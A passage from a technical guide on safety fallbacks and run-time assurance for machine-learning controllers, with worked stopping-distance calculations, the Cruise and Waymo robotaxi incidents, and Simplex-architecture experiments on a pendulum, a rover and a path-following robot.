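| Hospital ventilator | The patient gets no air | The patient breathing with help from another source | A simple fixed breathing rate, and an alarm that brings a nurse |

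For an aircraft, a balancing robot or a ventilator, the fallback has to keep doing part of the original job, though it can do it more simply. An aircraft's backup controller has to keep the wings level and reach a runway, but it does not have to save fuel or give passengers a smooth ride. Engineers still have to prove far more about this controller than they would about a brake.

The safe state can also depend on the hazard. If a two-legged robot is about to topple, cutting power to its motors makes things worse. If the robot has trapped somebody's hand in its knee joint, cutting power may be right, and a controlled crouch could crush the hand. An emergency stop button that always does the same thing will be wrong in one of these cases.

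A safe state may exist but be out of reach. An aircraft that has just taken off has little height and few places to land. Cars have a milder version of this problem. An investigation report that Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company, filed with a California regulator includes the fallback scheme for its driverless taxis. After a malfunction that put normal driving at risk, the car was to pull over. If it had lost part of its main driving function, it was to slow down gradually while steering clear of junctions. If it had lost the whole function, it was to brake to a stop in its lane. Reaching the best stopping place takes the most working equipment, so the car with the worst failure stops in the most exposed position. An assessor has to judge each of these stops separately, because a stop that is acceptable in a quiet street may not be acceptable on a fast road.

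The car industry calls the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name overstates the requirement. The defining document requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal by any objective measure. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, writes that he has spent four years pressing for a minimum standard for what may count. He says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably lose its "level 4" classification, which is for cars that handle their own failures without a person. A supplier's statement that a vehicle "achieves a minimal risk condition" therefore does not answer the first of the five questions.

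### The time budget

A fallback works only if it finishes before the harm occurs:

detection + decision + switching + manoeuvre < time to harm

Detection is the time the monitor takes to pick up the problem, and decision is the time it takes to conclude that the fallback should act. Switching is the time until the fallback has control, and manoeuvre is the time the fallback then takes to reach the safe state. Timing starts when the hazard arises, which may be well before the monitor registers it. The assessor should use the shortest time to harm that can occur within the operating conditions, because an average would leave some cases uncovered.

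Slow systems give the fallback more time to act. If a tank heats up by 2 °C a minute and becomes dangerous 30 °C above its alarm temperature, the fallback has 15 minutes after the alarm. Winther and Fredriksen point out that many systems change slowly enough for a monitor to watch the AI's effect on the system instead of judging each output. This leaves the AI the most freedom, because the monitor intervenes only at the last possible moment, but it requires good knowledge of when that moment is.

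The yard vehicle has much less time. It slows down while it is using up its budget, so it is easier to do the calculation in metres than in seconds. Say that the scanner needs 0.1 seconds to detect an obstacle, its electronics need 0.1 seconds to cut the motor and release the brakes, and the brakes need another 0.2 seconds to take hold. For those 0.4 seconds, the vehicle continues at full speed. It then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. With speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a, the stopping distance is

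s = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

At 4 metres per second, the vehicle travels 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 metres before the brakes take hold and 16 ÷ 4 = 4 metres while braking, a total of 5.6 metres. If the scanner's protective zone reaches only 5 metres ahead, it is 0.6 metres too short, and the vehicle hits the person at about 1.5 metres per second with loaded trailers pushing from behind. The scanner can't prevent a collision at this speed if the detector misses someone, so the detector is essential.

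Setting the stopping distance to D = 5 metres and solving for the speed gives

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at = √(0.64 + 20) − 0.8 = 3.7 metres per second.

Below about 3.7 metres per second, the scanner stops the vehicle in time, so the detector's rating drops to "important". The speed limit lowers the rating without any change to the network, the scanner or the brakes. It slows a 500-metre run only slightly, from 125 seconds to 135.

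The operator could keep the higher speed by making up the 0.6-metre shortfall in stopping distance. At 4 metres per second, the vehicle needs 4 metres to brake, which leaves 1 metre of the zone, or 0.25 seconds, for it to react. The operator could cut the reaction time from 0.4 to 0.25 seconds, extend the zone to 5.6 metres, or increase the braking to 2.4 metres per second squared if the loads can withstand it.

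However, a limit of 3.7 metres per second leaves no margin. It is calculated for a stationary person and dry ground. The table shows the same calculation for less favourable conditions.

| Conditions | Highest speed at which the scanner is enough |
|---|---|
| Person standing still, dry ground | 3.7 m/s |
| Person standing still, wet ground that halves the braking rate | 2.8 m/s |
| Person walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, dry ground | 2.5 m/s |
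| Person walking towards the vehicle, wet ground | 1.6 m/s |

If the vehicle has to work in the rain among people who may walk towards it, its speed limit falls to walking pace. It would need a protective zone of about 14.5 metres to run at 3.7 metres per second in those conditions. A zone that large would contain a parked trailer or a pallet most of the time, so the vehicle would hardly move. The operator might prefer separate limits for dry and wet days, if something dependable selects between them.

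The speed limit also has to hold when the learned component has failed. In the yard vehicle, the driving program sets the speed and shares a computer with the detector, so a fault in that computer could leave the vehicle running at 4 metres per second while the detector fails to report people ahead. A separate governor in the motor controller avoids this. Its limit should also be hard to change, because a shift manager who raises it from 3.7 to 4 metres per second to save ten seconds a trip makes the detector essential again, even though the software hasn't changed.

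### Fallbacks that need to know what is around them

A vehicle can brake in a straight line if its scanner detects that something is there, without knowing what it is or where it is going. Steering to the side of the road requires more information, because the vehicle must first establish that no one is standing there, and on a public road it usually relies on a neural network to do so. If the vehicle is pulling over because that network failed, the fallback depends on the failed network.

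Engineers can reduce this problem by having the vehicle store a clear escape path while everything works and follow it blindly after a failure. The path can be relied on for a second or two at most, since people and traffic move.

Slowing down is a useful middle course. The National Academies describe a vehicle whose vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. They recommend that the vehicle slow down and move closer, where the system may recognise the object. The vehicle can slow down without knowing what the object is, and at a lower speed a conventional scanner may be able to stop the vehicle in time.

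A fallback that starts only when the network's confidence is low still depends on the network, which can be wrong about a new kind of object even when its confidence is high. A permanent speed limit avoids this weakness because it applies whether or not a problem is detected.

### The objection that AI has no conventional substitute

In its report for the UK nuclear regulator, Adelard considers a conventional backup system for an AI component "unlikely to be possible" in most cases. Developers use AI for tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, and if a conventional program could work out the right output for every input, the operator would presumably use that program instead of the AI. Any monitor still needs a recovery strategy, which typically means reaching a safe state, handing over to another system, or both. Adelard expects any handover to be to a person.

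A safe fallback can be much less capable than the learned component it replaces, so one may exist even where no conventional program performs as well as a good network, as in recognising pedestrians. When a railway signalling system detects certain faults, it sets the signals to "stop", which prevents collisions but halts the trains. Winther and Fredriksen apply the same reasoning to four functions of a modern car: adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane assistance and collision avoidance. They count only the last two as safety functions, and say that lidar or radar with simple rules can handle collision avoidance. A network can then run the cruise control, driving more smoothly than simple rules would, without safety depending on it.

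In return, they accept more frequent interruptions to the system's work, because the AI will tend to trigger the safety functions when it behaves unexpectedly. They regard this as a reliability problem, which is preferable to a safety problem because engineers usually need much less rigorous evidence to manage it.

Adelard also includes a safe state among the possible recovery strategies, which narrows the disagreement. The objection is very weak in the freight yard and strongest where the system can't reach a safe state without doing the difficult task itself. For example, a car in the middle lane of a motorway may have to change lanes twice in traffic before it can stop anywhere reasonable.

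The reply also has a weakness, because it assumes that an unnecessary intervention reduces only reliability. That is true of the plant in Winther and Fredriksen's example, where a shutdown costs money but injures nobody. The assumption was false in two cases involving robotaxis in San Francisco.

### A fallback that moved when it should have stayed still

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi began to brake just before it hit her at about 30 km/h. One of its front wheels ran over her, and it stopped with her underneath. According to Koopman, who reconstructed the sequence from the investigation reports, it set off again about a twentieth of a second later to pull over. It dragged her for about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. A wheel then began to spin because her body was resisting the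 motion, and the software detected the wheel slip and stopped the car. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying put after a collision, depending on where the impact was, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. It classified this impact as a side collision, so it pulled over as its fallback. The engineering consultancy Exponent, whose root-cause analysis Cruise published with its investigation report, found another contributing error. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the design allowed it to stop, but the edge of that lane was wrongly labelled on the map, so the software rejected the position and looked for another.

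The car had therefore reached a reasonably safe state and then left it. To move again safely, it needed the pedestrian's location, but its tracking of her had become intermittent before the impact, partly because its own body blocked the lidar's view of the area near the bumper. The software used the same tracking information to diagnose the crash. The poor tracking thus contributed to both the late braking and the wrong choice of fallback, which makes it a common cause. The investigators found no broken hardware and no software fault of the usual kind, so a failure analysis limited to breakdowns would have missed it.

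Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman concludes that waiting briefly for their advice would have been justified after any detected collision. A simple wheel-slip check, which needed no information about the surroundings, triggered the car's final stop.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, said in its recall summary that further movement after a crash can worsen an injury or cause another crash. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the accident happened. If the true rate were one in 10 million miles, the chance of at least one such accident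 in five million miles would be about 39%. At one in 100 million miles, it would be only 5%. A single accident can't establish the true rate, but it fits the higher rate better.

Koopman suggests that the car was designed to get out of the way promptly after any incident because robotaxis had previously stopped in traffic and blocked streets, and the public had severely criticized the company for it. But this design requires the car to move before anyone knows what is underneath it.

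### A fallback that stopped too many cars at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. The robotaxi company Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some cars held up traffic while they waited for an answer.

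SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported after a public hearing on 2 March 2026 that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo mentioned congestion in its account but did not give the number of stalled cars.

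For a single car on an ordinary day, waiting for remote staff to answer is a reasonable fallback. It failed here because a common cause, the power cut, made hundreds of cars need the same staff at once. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 20 remote staff, who each take half a minute to answer a request and so can answer 40 a minute between them. On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour, or about 17 a minute across the fleet, and the cars hardly wait at all. In a power cut, each car needs help at a junction after every four minutes of driving. Answering all 1,000 cars once takes 25 minutes, so each car drives for 4 minutes and then blocks a junction for about 21. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car, so outsiders can't do this calculation for its real fleet.

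Lost communications may have added to the trouble. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also affected mobile phone networks. Smith, writing before the company had given its explanation, suggested this and poor handling of the queue of requests as possible causes. He also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff would have had to free particular cars first. A fallback that treats each car separately can't easily prioritize cars in this way.

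Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park. It announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m. that Saturday, and the fleet was back on the roads on Sunday afternoon (Mission Local, 2025). Parking at the roadside relies on the car's perception, so it would have been the wrong fallback for a fault in the perception network. In this case the car's perception still worked during the power cut, so parking was better than waiting at a junction. When a system needs different fallbacks for different failures, something has to choose between them, and the Cruise car chose wrongly.

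Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests for human checks, but it also makes safety at those junctions depend more on the software's choice. Cruise, by contrast, made its cars stay put more often after a crash. Both changes make sense as responses to the incidents that prompted them, but Waymo's slightly increases the risk that a car will proceed when it should wait, while Cruise's makes it slightly more likely that a car will stay stopped when it should move.

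An assessor should apply the first and last of the five questions to everyone affected and to the whole fleet. If the yard has ten vehicles and one radio failure stops them all, they must not be able to block the gate an ambulance would use.

### What to do when there is no fallback

Sometimes one of the answers remains "no". For example, the yard vehicle's scanner does not cover the sides of its trailers. The operator has several ways to deal with this gap.

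Restricting the use is often the quickest option. The operator could run the vehicle only when the yard is closed to pedestrians, with switches that cut the motor if anyone opens a gate. Adelard suggests narrowing the operating conditions until a conventional device can check them, or changing the surroundings to suit the system. For example, a network that needs good light could work in an area with permanent lamps and a light meter. But a network allowed to act only on inputs that engineers have already tested loses the ability to deal with new ones, which was a main reason for using it.

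A redesign can remove the gap. Skirts along the trailers would keep people away from the wheels, and side scanners would stop the vehicle if they detected someone. Engineers can also change the learned component's job so that its mistakes are caught before they cause harm. For example, Adelard suggests testing an AI's planned sequence of actions on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant. If a conventional check can recognise a good plan, the AI can fail most of the time and still be useful, because it only has to produce one good plan. This suits planning and design work, where there is time to try again, but it doesn't help detect a person beside a moving trailer.

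Both of these can lower the rating. If neither is practical, the operator can try to assure the component directly, but the component remains essential. In the earlier example, people walk into the side of a trailer about once every 50 hours. The operator would need 3,000 encounters without a miss to support a limit of one miss in a thousand, and collecting them would take 150,000 hours of normal work. Staged trials with dummies, at one a minute, would take 50 hours, but dummies do not behave like people in a hurry. Even a detector that meets the limit could cause one accident every 50,000 hours from this hazard alone.

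The operator could also argue that the vehicle does more good than harm, but this depends on what share of the detector's misses happen in fog that blinds the scanner too, which nobody can estimate well. If human drivers in the same yard cause one serious accident every 20,000 hours, the vehicle is safer by the earlier estimates. It has one accident every 50,000 hours involving people in front of it and another every 50,000 involving people beside its trailers, or one every 25,000 hours in total. But if 5% of the detector's misses happen in such fog, the total becomes one in about 7,000 hours, and the human drivers are much safer. The argument is also poor if trailer skirts would prevent most of the accidents at little cost.

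A good overall record can also distract from a specific fault. After the October 2023 accident, the fault was still present in all 950 vehicles in Cruise's fleet. Koopman reports that the company's chief executive justified keeping the fleet on the road by calling the accident an "extremely rare event" and pointing to its general safety record.

The remaining option is not to deploy the component, or to delay deploying it. Adelard expects that AI will not be an option in some highly critical applications. In less extreme cases, the operator can reduce the AI's autonomy or keep a trained person on board until a fallback exists. Koopman thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. In the freight yard, the operator could similarly keep a driver in the cab until the trailers are fitted with skirts.

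## Switching from a learned controller to a verified one

A system with a safe fallback also needs a rule for when to use it. The yard vehicle's scanner uses a crude rule that stops the vehicle whenever anything comes within 5 metres. At 1 metre per second the vehicle needs only 0.65 metres to stop, so it would make many needless stops while slowly approaching a loading dock. A better monitor would account for speed and leave the learned component in control as long as the fallback could still prevent an accident.

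In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller, here a neural network, normally runs the system while a less capable verified controller stands by. A monitor checks the system's state many times a second and switches to the verified controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe. The design doesn't require any proof about the network. If the monitor and the verified controller are independent of the network, the network is rated "important".

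### From factory upgrades to flight control

Simplex began as a way to upgrade industrial software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the control program had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars. Running several identical computers and taking a majority vote did not solve this problem, because a minority of upgraded computers would be outvoted, and a bug in an upgraded majority would make the system fail. Sha and colleagues proposed that the controllers need not agree as long as each kept the plant out of states that cause damage or injury, so an old controller could protect the plant from a new one.

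Lui Sha developed the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but verified. A small verified checker lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, change or delete any, and then checks whether they are in order. If the fast program is wrong or late, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the output is correct no matter what does the fast sorting.

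A control command is harder to check, since often nobody can say whether a particular steering angle is the right one. Sha instead checks the state that the command would lead to. If the verified controller could still control the system from that state, the monitor allows the command, whether or not it is the right one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight control program is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft. Its secondary program uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal program, the 777 should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary program can keep it stable.

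### The recoverable region and the switching rule

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the verified controller can keep the system safe from then on. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 5 metres from a wall, has not hit anything, but no ordinary brake can save it. The monitor therefore has to act at the edge of the recoverable region, and it does so by repeating the same routine at every control step:

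1. Measure the current state.
2. Work out every state the system could be in at the end of the step if the learned controller stays in charge.
3. If all of those states are recoverable, carry out the learned controller's command.
4. If any of them is not, use the verified controller instead.
5. Once the verified controller is in charge, return control only when the state is well inside the region.

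Suppose that a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second, and that the verified controller simply brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At speed v, the car needs v² ÷ (2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 10 metres here. But the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the network could accelerate the car at up to 2 metres per second squared. In the worst case, during one step:

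distance covered = 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres

speed at the end = 10 + 2 × 0.1 = 10.2 metres per second

braking distance from there = 10.2² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10.40 metres

The monitor must therefore switch when about 11.4 metres remain. If it ignored the extra step and switched at 10 metres, it could give the network one more step when the obstacle was just over 10 metres away. The car would then be 9 metres from the obstacle, moving at 10.2 metres per second, and would hit it at about 3.7 metres per second.

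The switching distance depends heavily on the time between checks. With a check every half second, the same calculation gives 17.4 metres. A monitor that reads the network's command can switch later, because it doesn't have to assume the worst possible command. If the network is already braking gently at 1 metre per second squared, the monitor can leave it in control until 10.8 metres remain, provided the brakes reliably do what the network commands.

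Engineers still have to verify everything around the network. Sha lists three properties to verify: faults in the unverified part cannot corrupt the monitor or the verified controller, both run on time, and the verified controller works correctly despite the faults it is meant to tolerate. A proof about braking distances gives little assurance if a crash in the network's software can freeze the monitor.

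### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. ASTM's standard for it is F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021 edition). The standard calls the learned component a "complex function" and the verified controller a "recovery function", and it allows a person to take either role. Besides the monitor and the switch, it includes an "input manager", which checks data from untrusted sources before the monitor uses them. The appendices include worked examples of ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot.

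Before that edition came out, working group members Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues wrote in the paper *ASTM F3269* that the protective parts need the assurance level that the complex function's job calls for. If the job is level A, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all be level A, but the complex function itself can be something that no one could certify. This looks more lenient than ARP4754A, which allows neither of two independent parts to fall below level C where a failure would be catastrophic. F3269 refers developers to ARP4754A for the safety assessment, so they would probably have to settle the point with the certification authority.

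The designer also has to check that every condition in which the complex function is meant to operate has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to develop it or forbid operation in that condition. F3269 calls this range of conditions "coverage", a word also used for the share of dangerous failures caught.

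ASTM lists easier updates as one benefit, since developers can change the complex function after certification with less further approval. Reducing approval is reasonable if the monitor's proof holds for every command the function could give. It is unsafe if the monitor catches only some failures, because retraining can change which failures occur, as Terrosi and colleagues found with their simulated car.

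### Ways to compute the region

For a car that brakes in a straight line, one formula gives the whole recoverable region. Most systems have no such formula, so engineers estimate the region. The monitor may switch too late if the estimate is too large, and it switches earlier than necessary if the estimate is too small, which reduces performance. Engineers therefore look for the largest region they can prove lies inside the true one.

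The oldest method uses a Lyapunov function V, which behaves rather like energy. V is zero at the verified controller's target state and keeps falling while that controller runs. If V falls everywhere inside a contour, the system can't cross the contour from inside, so every state inside is recoverable, provided none is itself dangerous. A common choice is V = xᵀPx, where x lists the measured quantities, such as angles and speeds, and P is a table of weights. The monitor can evaluate this with only a few multiplications. However, its contours are ellipses, or ellipsoids in higher dimensions, and the true recoverable region seldom has that shape, so the estimate leaves out many recoverable states.

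Reachability analysis can map recoverable regions with irregular shapes. A computer takes a small block of starting states and calculates everywhere the system could go from there under the verified controller, allowing for uncertainty. If all the resulting states are safe and the system ends up somewhere already known to be stable, the whole block is recoverable. However, the computer has to enclose each set of states in a manageable shape, such as a box, which includes some states that the system cannot reach. This excess grows with every step, which engineers call the wrapping effect. The calculation is also usually too slow to run on board. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each controller setting, for a small robot described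 by only two quantities.

The simplest method is forward simulation. The monitor takes the predicted state, runs a model of the verified controller from there, and checks whether the system stays safe. This works for anything engineers can simulate and needs no special mathematics. But each run follows one path under one set of assumptions. A successful simulated stop on a dry road doesn't show that the car could stop on a wet one, or from a slightly higher speed. Simulation amounts to proof only if engineers can identify and simulate the worst case, as in the braking example.

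### Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

A switch hands over the whole task at once. The alternative is a safety filter, which leaves the learned controller in charge and changes each command as little as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands for which

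rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a constant that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

For the car, h can be the distance left minus the braking distance, or d − v² ÷ 10. With α equal to 1 per second, the rule works out as a limit on the acceleration a:

a ≤ 5 × (h ÷ v − 1)

The table compares this with the switching monitor. Each row assumes the car is still travelling at 10 metres per second when it reaches that distance.

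| Distance left | Highest acceleration the filter allows | Switching monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 5 m/s², more than the car can manage | Leaves the network in charge |
| 20 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) | Leaves the network in charge |
| 15 m | −2.5 m/s² (moderate braking) | Leaves the network in charge |
| 11.4 m | −4.3 m/s² | Brakes at 5 m/s² |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) | Already braking |

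The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, which suits passengers and loaded trailers. The network also keeps control of the steering, unless the filter limits that too. In practice the filter would need a margin for the delay between checks, as the switching monitor does.

Jäger and colleagues reviewed the drawbacks of filtering commands before choosing to switch controllers instead. For some systems, finding the smallest safe change to a command is a standard calculation, but for others it is hard to guarantee that the computer will finish in time. There may also be no safe command, for example if a vehicle has to keep its distance from both an obstacle ahead and a lorry close behind. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations can make the filter turn on and off rapidly, which wears out motors and brakes. For a complicated system with limited brakes or motors, constructing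 a valid barrier function is still an open problem.

Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the verified one more weight as danger approaches. This makes the handover smooth, but the average of two sensible commands can be a bad one. If the network steers left around a post and the verified controller steers right, the blended command may send the vehicle straight into the post. Jäger and colleagues consider blending hard to certify for this reason. Switching is easier to analyse because only one controller acts at a time.

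### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two systems of this kind. In both, the neural network and the safety functions ran on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one computer into isolated parts. The network ran under ordinary Linux. The monitor and the verified controller had their own processor cores and memory, and only their part of the system could operate the motors.

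In the first system, a small network with 769 parameters balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm, and a monitor checked it every 2 milliseconds. The recoverable region was estimated as an ellipse using a Lyapunov function V, scaled to be 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the region's edge. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to a conventional controller, which restored the balance, and the network resumed once V had fallen below 0.1. The monitor could also switch if the network's output was late. The slowest of 10,000 measured round trips through the network was almost late, taking 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

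The experimenters left out the prediction step, so the monitor acted on the pendulum's current state rather than on where the next command could take it. They acknowledge that the full guarantee requires prediction, but they omitted it because the timing was tight and the ellipse was so cautious that the pendulum could probably still recover from just outside it. In simulations that varied the model's parameters by 5%, all the points they tested along the edge were recoverable. This is good evidence for one pendulum in a laboratory, but the size of the margin that replaced the prediction is unproven.

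The second system was a four-wheeled rover that drove down a corridor. Its monitor used a lidar, not the camera. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor commanded a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. Another test simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more and the monitor limited its speed several times, but the rover finished the course without a collision.

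The rover had less protection at its sides because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger side zones would have caused too many false stops. Nesti and colleagues considered the smaller zones sufficient because the network could command at most 1 metre per second. But that limit was part of the untrusted side, and the simulated attacker removed it. The rover's protection against hitting the wall therefore depended partly on the component the monitor was supposed to guard against. A speed limit on the safe side would have avoided that dependence.

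The hypervisor also needs as much scrutiny as the monitor, because both the network and the verified controller rely on it. A fault in the chip or its power supply would stop the network, the monitor and the verified controller together. That is acceptable for the rover in the corridor if its wheels stop when commands cease, but a balancing pendulum would fall.

### When the model of the vehicle is wrong

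A proof about the recoverable region applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle. Jäger and colleagues measured how much the difference between the model and the real vehicle can matter, using a robot that had to follow a path along a pavement. They counted the robot as safe if it stayed within 1 metre of the path.

The engineers used two verified controllers, one driving at 1 metre per second and the other at 1.5. The slower one could recover from a wider range of states. The monitor let the high-performance controller continue if either verified controller could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the monitor could start with the slower controller and switch to the faster one when that became safe. The engineers had calculated beforehand which states were recoverable for each degree of bend in the path. During driving, the monitor used only the results for the upcoming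 bends, which gave a larger set of recoverable states than a single calculation covering all bends.

The first test was a simulation that used exactly the model behind the proof. In each of four set-ups, the experimenters ran 1,000 trials in which they made the high-performance controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. The monitor needed to look only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, as the theory predicted, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With both verified controllers available, the robot was on average 0.44 metres off the path when the monitor stepped in, compared with 0.39 metres with only the faster one, so the high-performance controller had slightly more freedom.

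They then moved to a more realistic simulator, with slipping wheels and noisy sensors, and finally to the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation on circular paths in any set-up. It also adds up the real robot's results over three curves and all combinations of controllers.

| Prediction | Worst deviation, realistic simulator | Worst deviation, real robot | Times the monitor stepped in | Safety violations |
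|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.3 m | 11.4 m | 48 | 27 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.2 m | 2.3 m | 58 | 36 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.8 m | 1.1 m | 129 | 3 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 70 | 0 |

One-step prediction was sufficient in theory, but with it the real robot strayed up to 11 metres from its path. The model left out wheel slip and motor response time, so the monitor often switched too late for the robot to recover. Predicting further ahead made up for this because the monitor switched earlier. Even the realistic simulator was slightly optimistic. Predicting ten steps ahead was enough there, but the real robot still broke the limit three times.

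The experimenters chose the longer prediction by trial and error, so the real robot's safety now depends on a tested margin instead of a proof. By the 3/n rule, 70 interventions without a violation support the claim that fewer than about 4% of interventions fail. Jäger and colleagues hope to include slip and motor delay in the model, which would restore the proof for those effects.

Only the last test used a learned controller. A neural network trained on a person's driving steered the robot around an urban test track three times, with a 12-step prediction. Excluding the start and end of the route, the monitor intervened about once a run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. The monitor's decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

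The braking car has the same weakness. If a wet road reduces its braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the required switching distance rises from 11.4 to 14.0 metres. If the monitor still switched at 11.4 metres, the car could hit the obstacle at about 4.6 metres per second. As with the yard vehicle's speed limit, the engineers have to base the switching distance on the worst braking they expect.

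### False alarms and rapid switching

Every margin that protects against a late switch makes needless switches more likely. The robot's monitor used a series of points along the path to estimate how sharply it was bending. When the monitor used few points, noise looked like sudden bends and triggered false alarms. Adding points made the estimate steadier, but it could then miss a sharp turn. The experimenters used the steadier estimate on the real robot, accepting some risk of missing a bend to avoid constant interruptions. The monitor still intervened once, for a single control period, because the navigation software had redrawn the path. Using several verified controllers reduces false alarms without this compromise, because it enlarges the region that the engineers can prove safe.

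Another problem is rapid switching between the two controllers, which can happen with the braking car. The monitor brakes with 11.4 metres left. A tenth of a second later, the car has slowed to 9.5 metres per second and has 10.43 metres left. The switching distance at that speed is 10.37 metres, so a monitor with a single threshold would return control to the network. If the network then accelerates, the monitor has to brake again at the next step. Passengers feel a jerk, and a loaded trailer may start to swing.

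Alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller alone would keep it stable, because neither runs long enough for its corrections to take effect. The usual remedy is a second threshold for returning control, such as the pendulum's value of 0.1. Engineers can also require each controller to run for a minimum time. Jäger and colleagues allowed switches between verified controllers only to one that recovers faster, which limited the number of switches in any one recovery. Varying their threshold for returning control to the high-performance controller made no consistent difference, probably because their recoverable region was large. However, the three violations at ten steps all occurred with the pair of verified controllers, and Jäger and colleagues traced them to moments when the monitor switched directly to the faster one during a recovery.

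### Commands that are safe now and cause trouble later

A monitor that looks only a second ahead can approve every command and still let the learned component drive into a dead end. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a monitor that also checks whether the journey can still succeed. It simulates the effect of each high-level command several steps ahead and rejects the command if the car would get too close to other traffic, miss a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of its fuel allowance.

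Each type of monitor was tested in 108 simulated drives, and faults were introduced into the route planner's commands. For instance, the planner might skip a checkpoint or waste so much of the allowance that the car could not finish.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Drives that entered a restricted area | Interventions per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
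| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety and mission rules, looking ahead | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

The ordinary Simplex monitor made no difference to the missions because it had no information about checkpoints or restricted areas. Checking the mission rules without prediction led to many interventions, but they came too late to help. Success was 52% with one step of prediction and 72% with four, and further steps added almost nothing. The planner in these drives followed written rules. In a smaller trial with a learned controller and 36 drives per method, success rose from 28% to 75%.

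Tsai and Hariri also counted feasible commands that the monitor rejected when there was no fault. The share was 8% with a four-step prediction and ranged from 1% to 11% at other lengths, with no clear pattern. The completion rates in this test are all multiples of a sixth, so there were probably only six drives at each setting, too few to choose between the prediction lengths.

The remaining failures are better evidence about the fallback than about the monitor. In all 30 failed drives that the paper analyses, the fallback took over but could not rescue the mission. In 24 of them, the car also broke the limits for safe driving. The fallback kept to its lane and slowed down, but nobody had proved that this was safe in dense traffic, where 21 of the failures occurred. Without a verified controller, there is no proven recoverable region, so even a monitor that switches in time may hand over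 to a fallback that can't keep the car safe.

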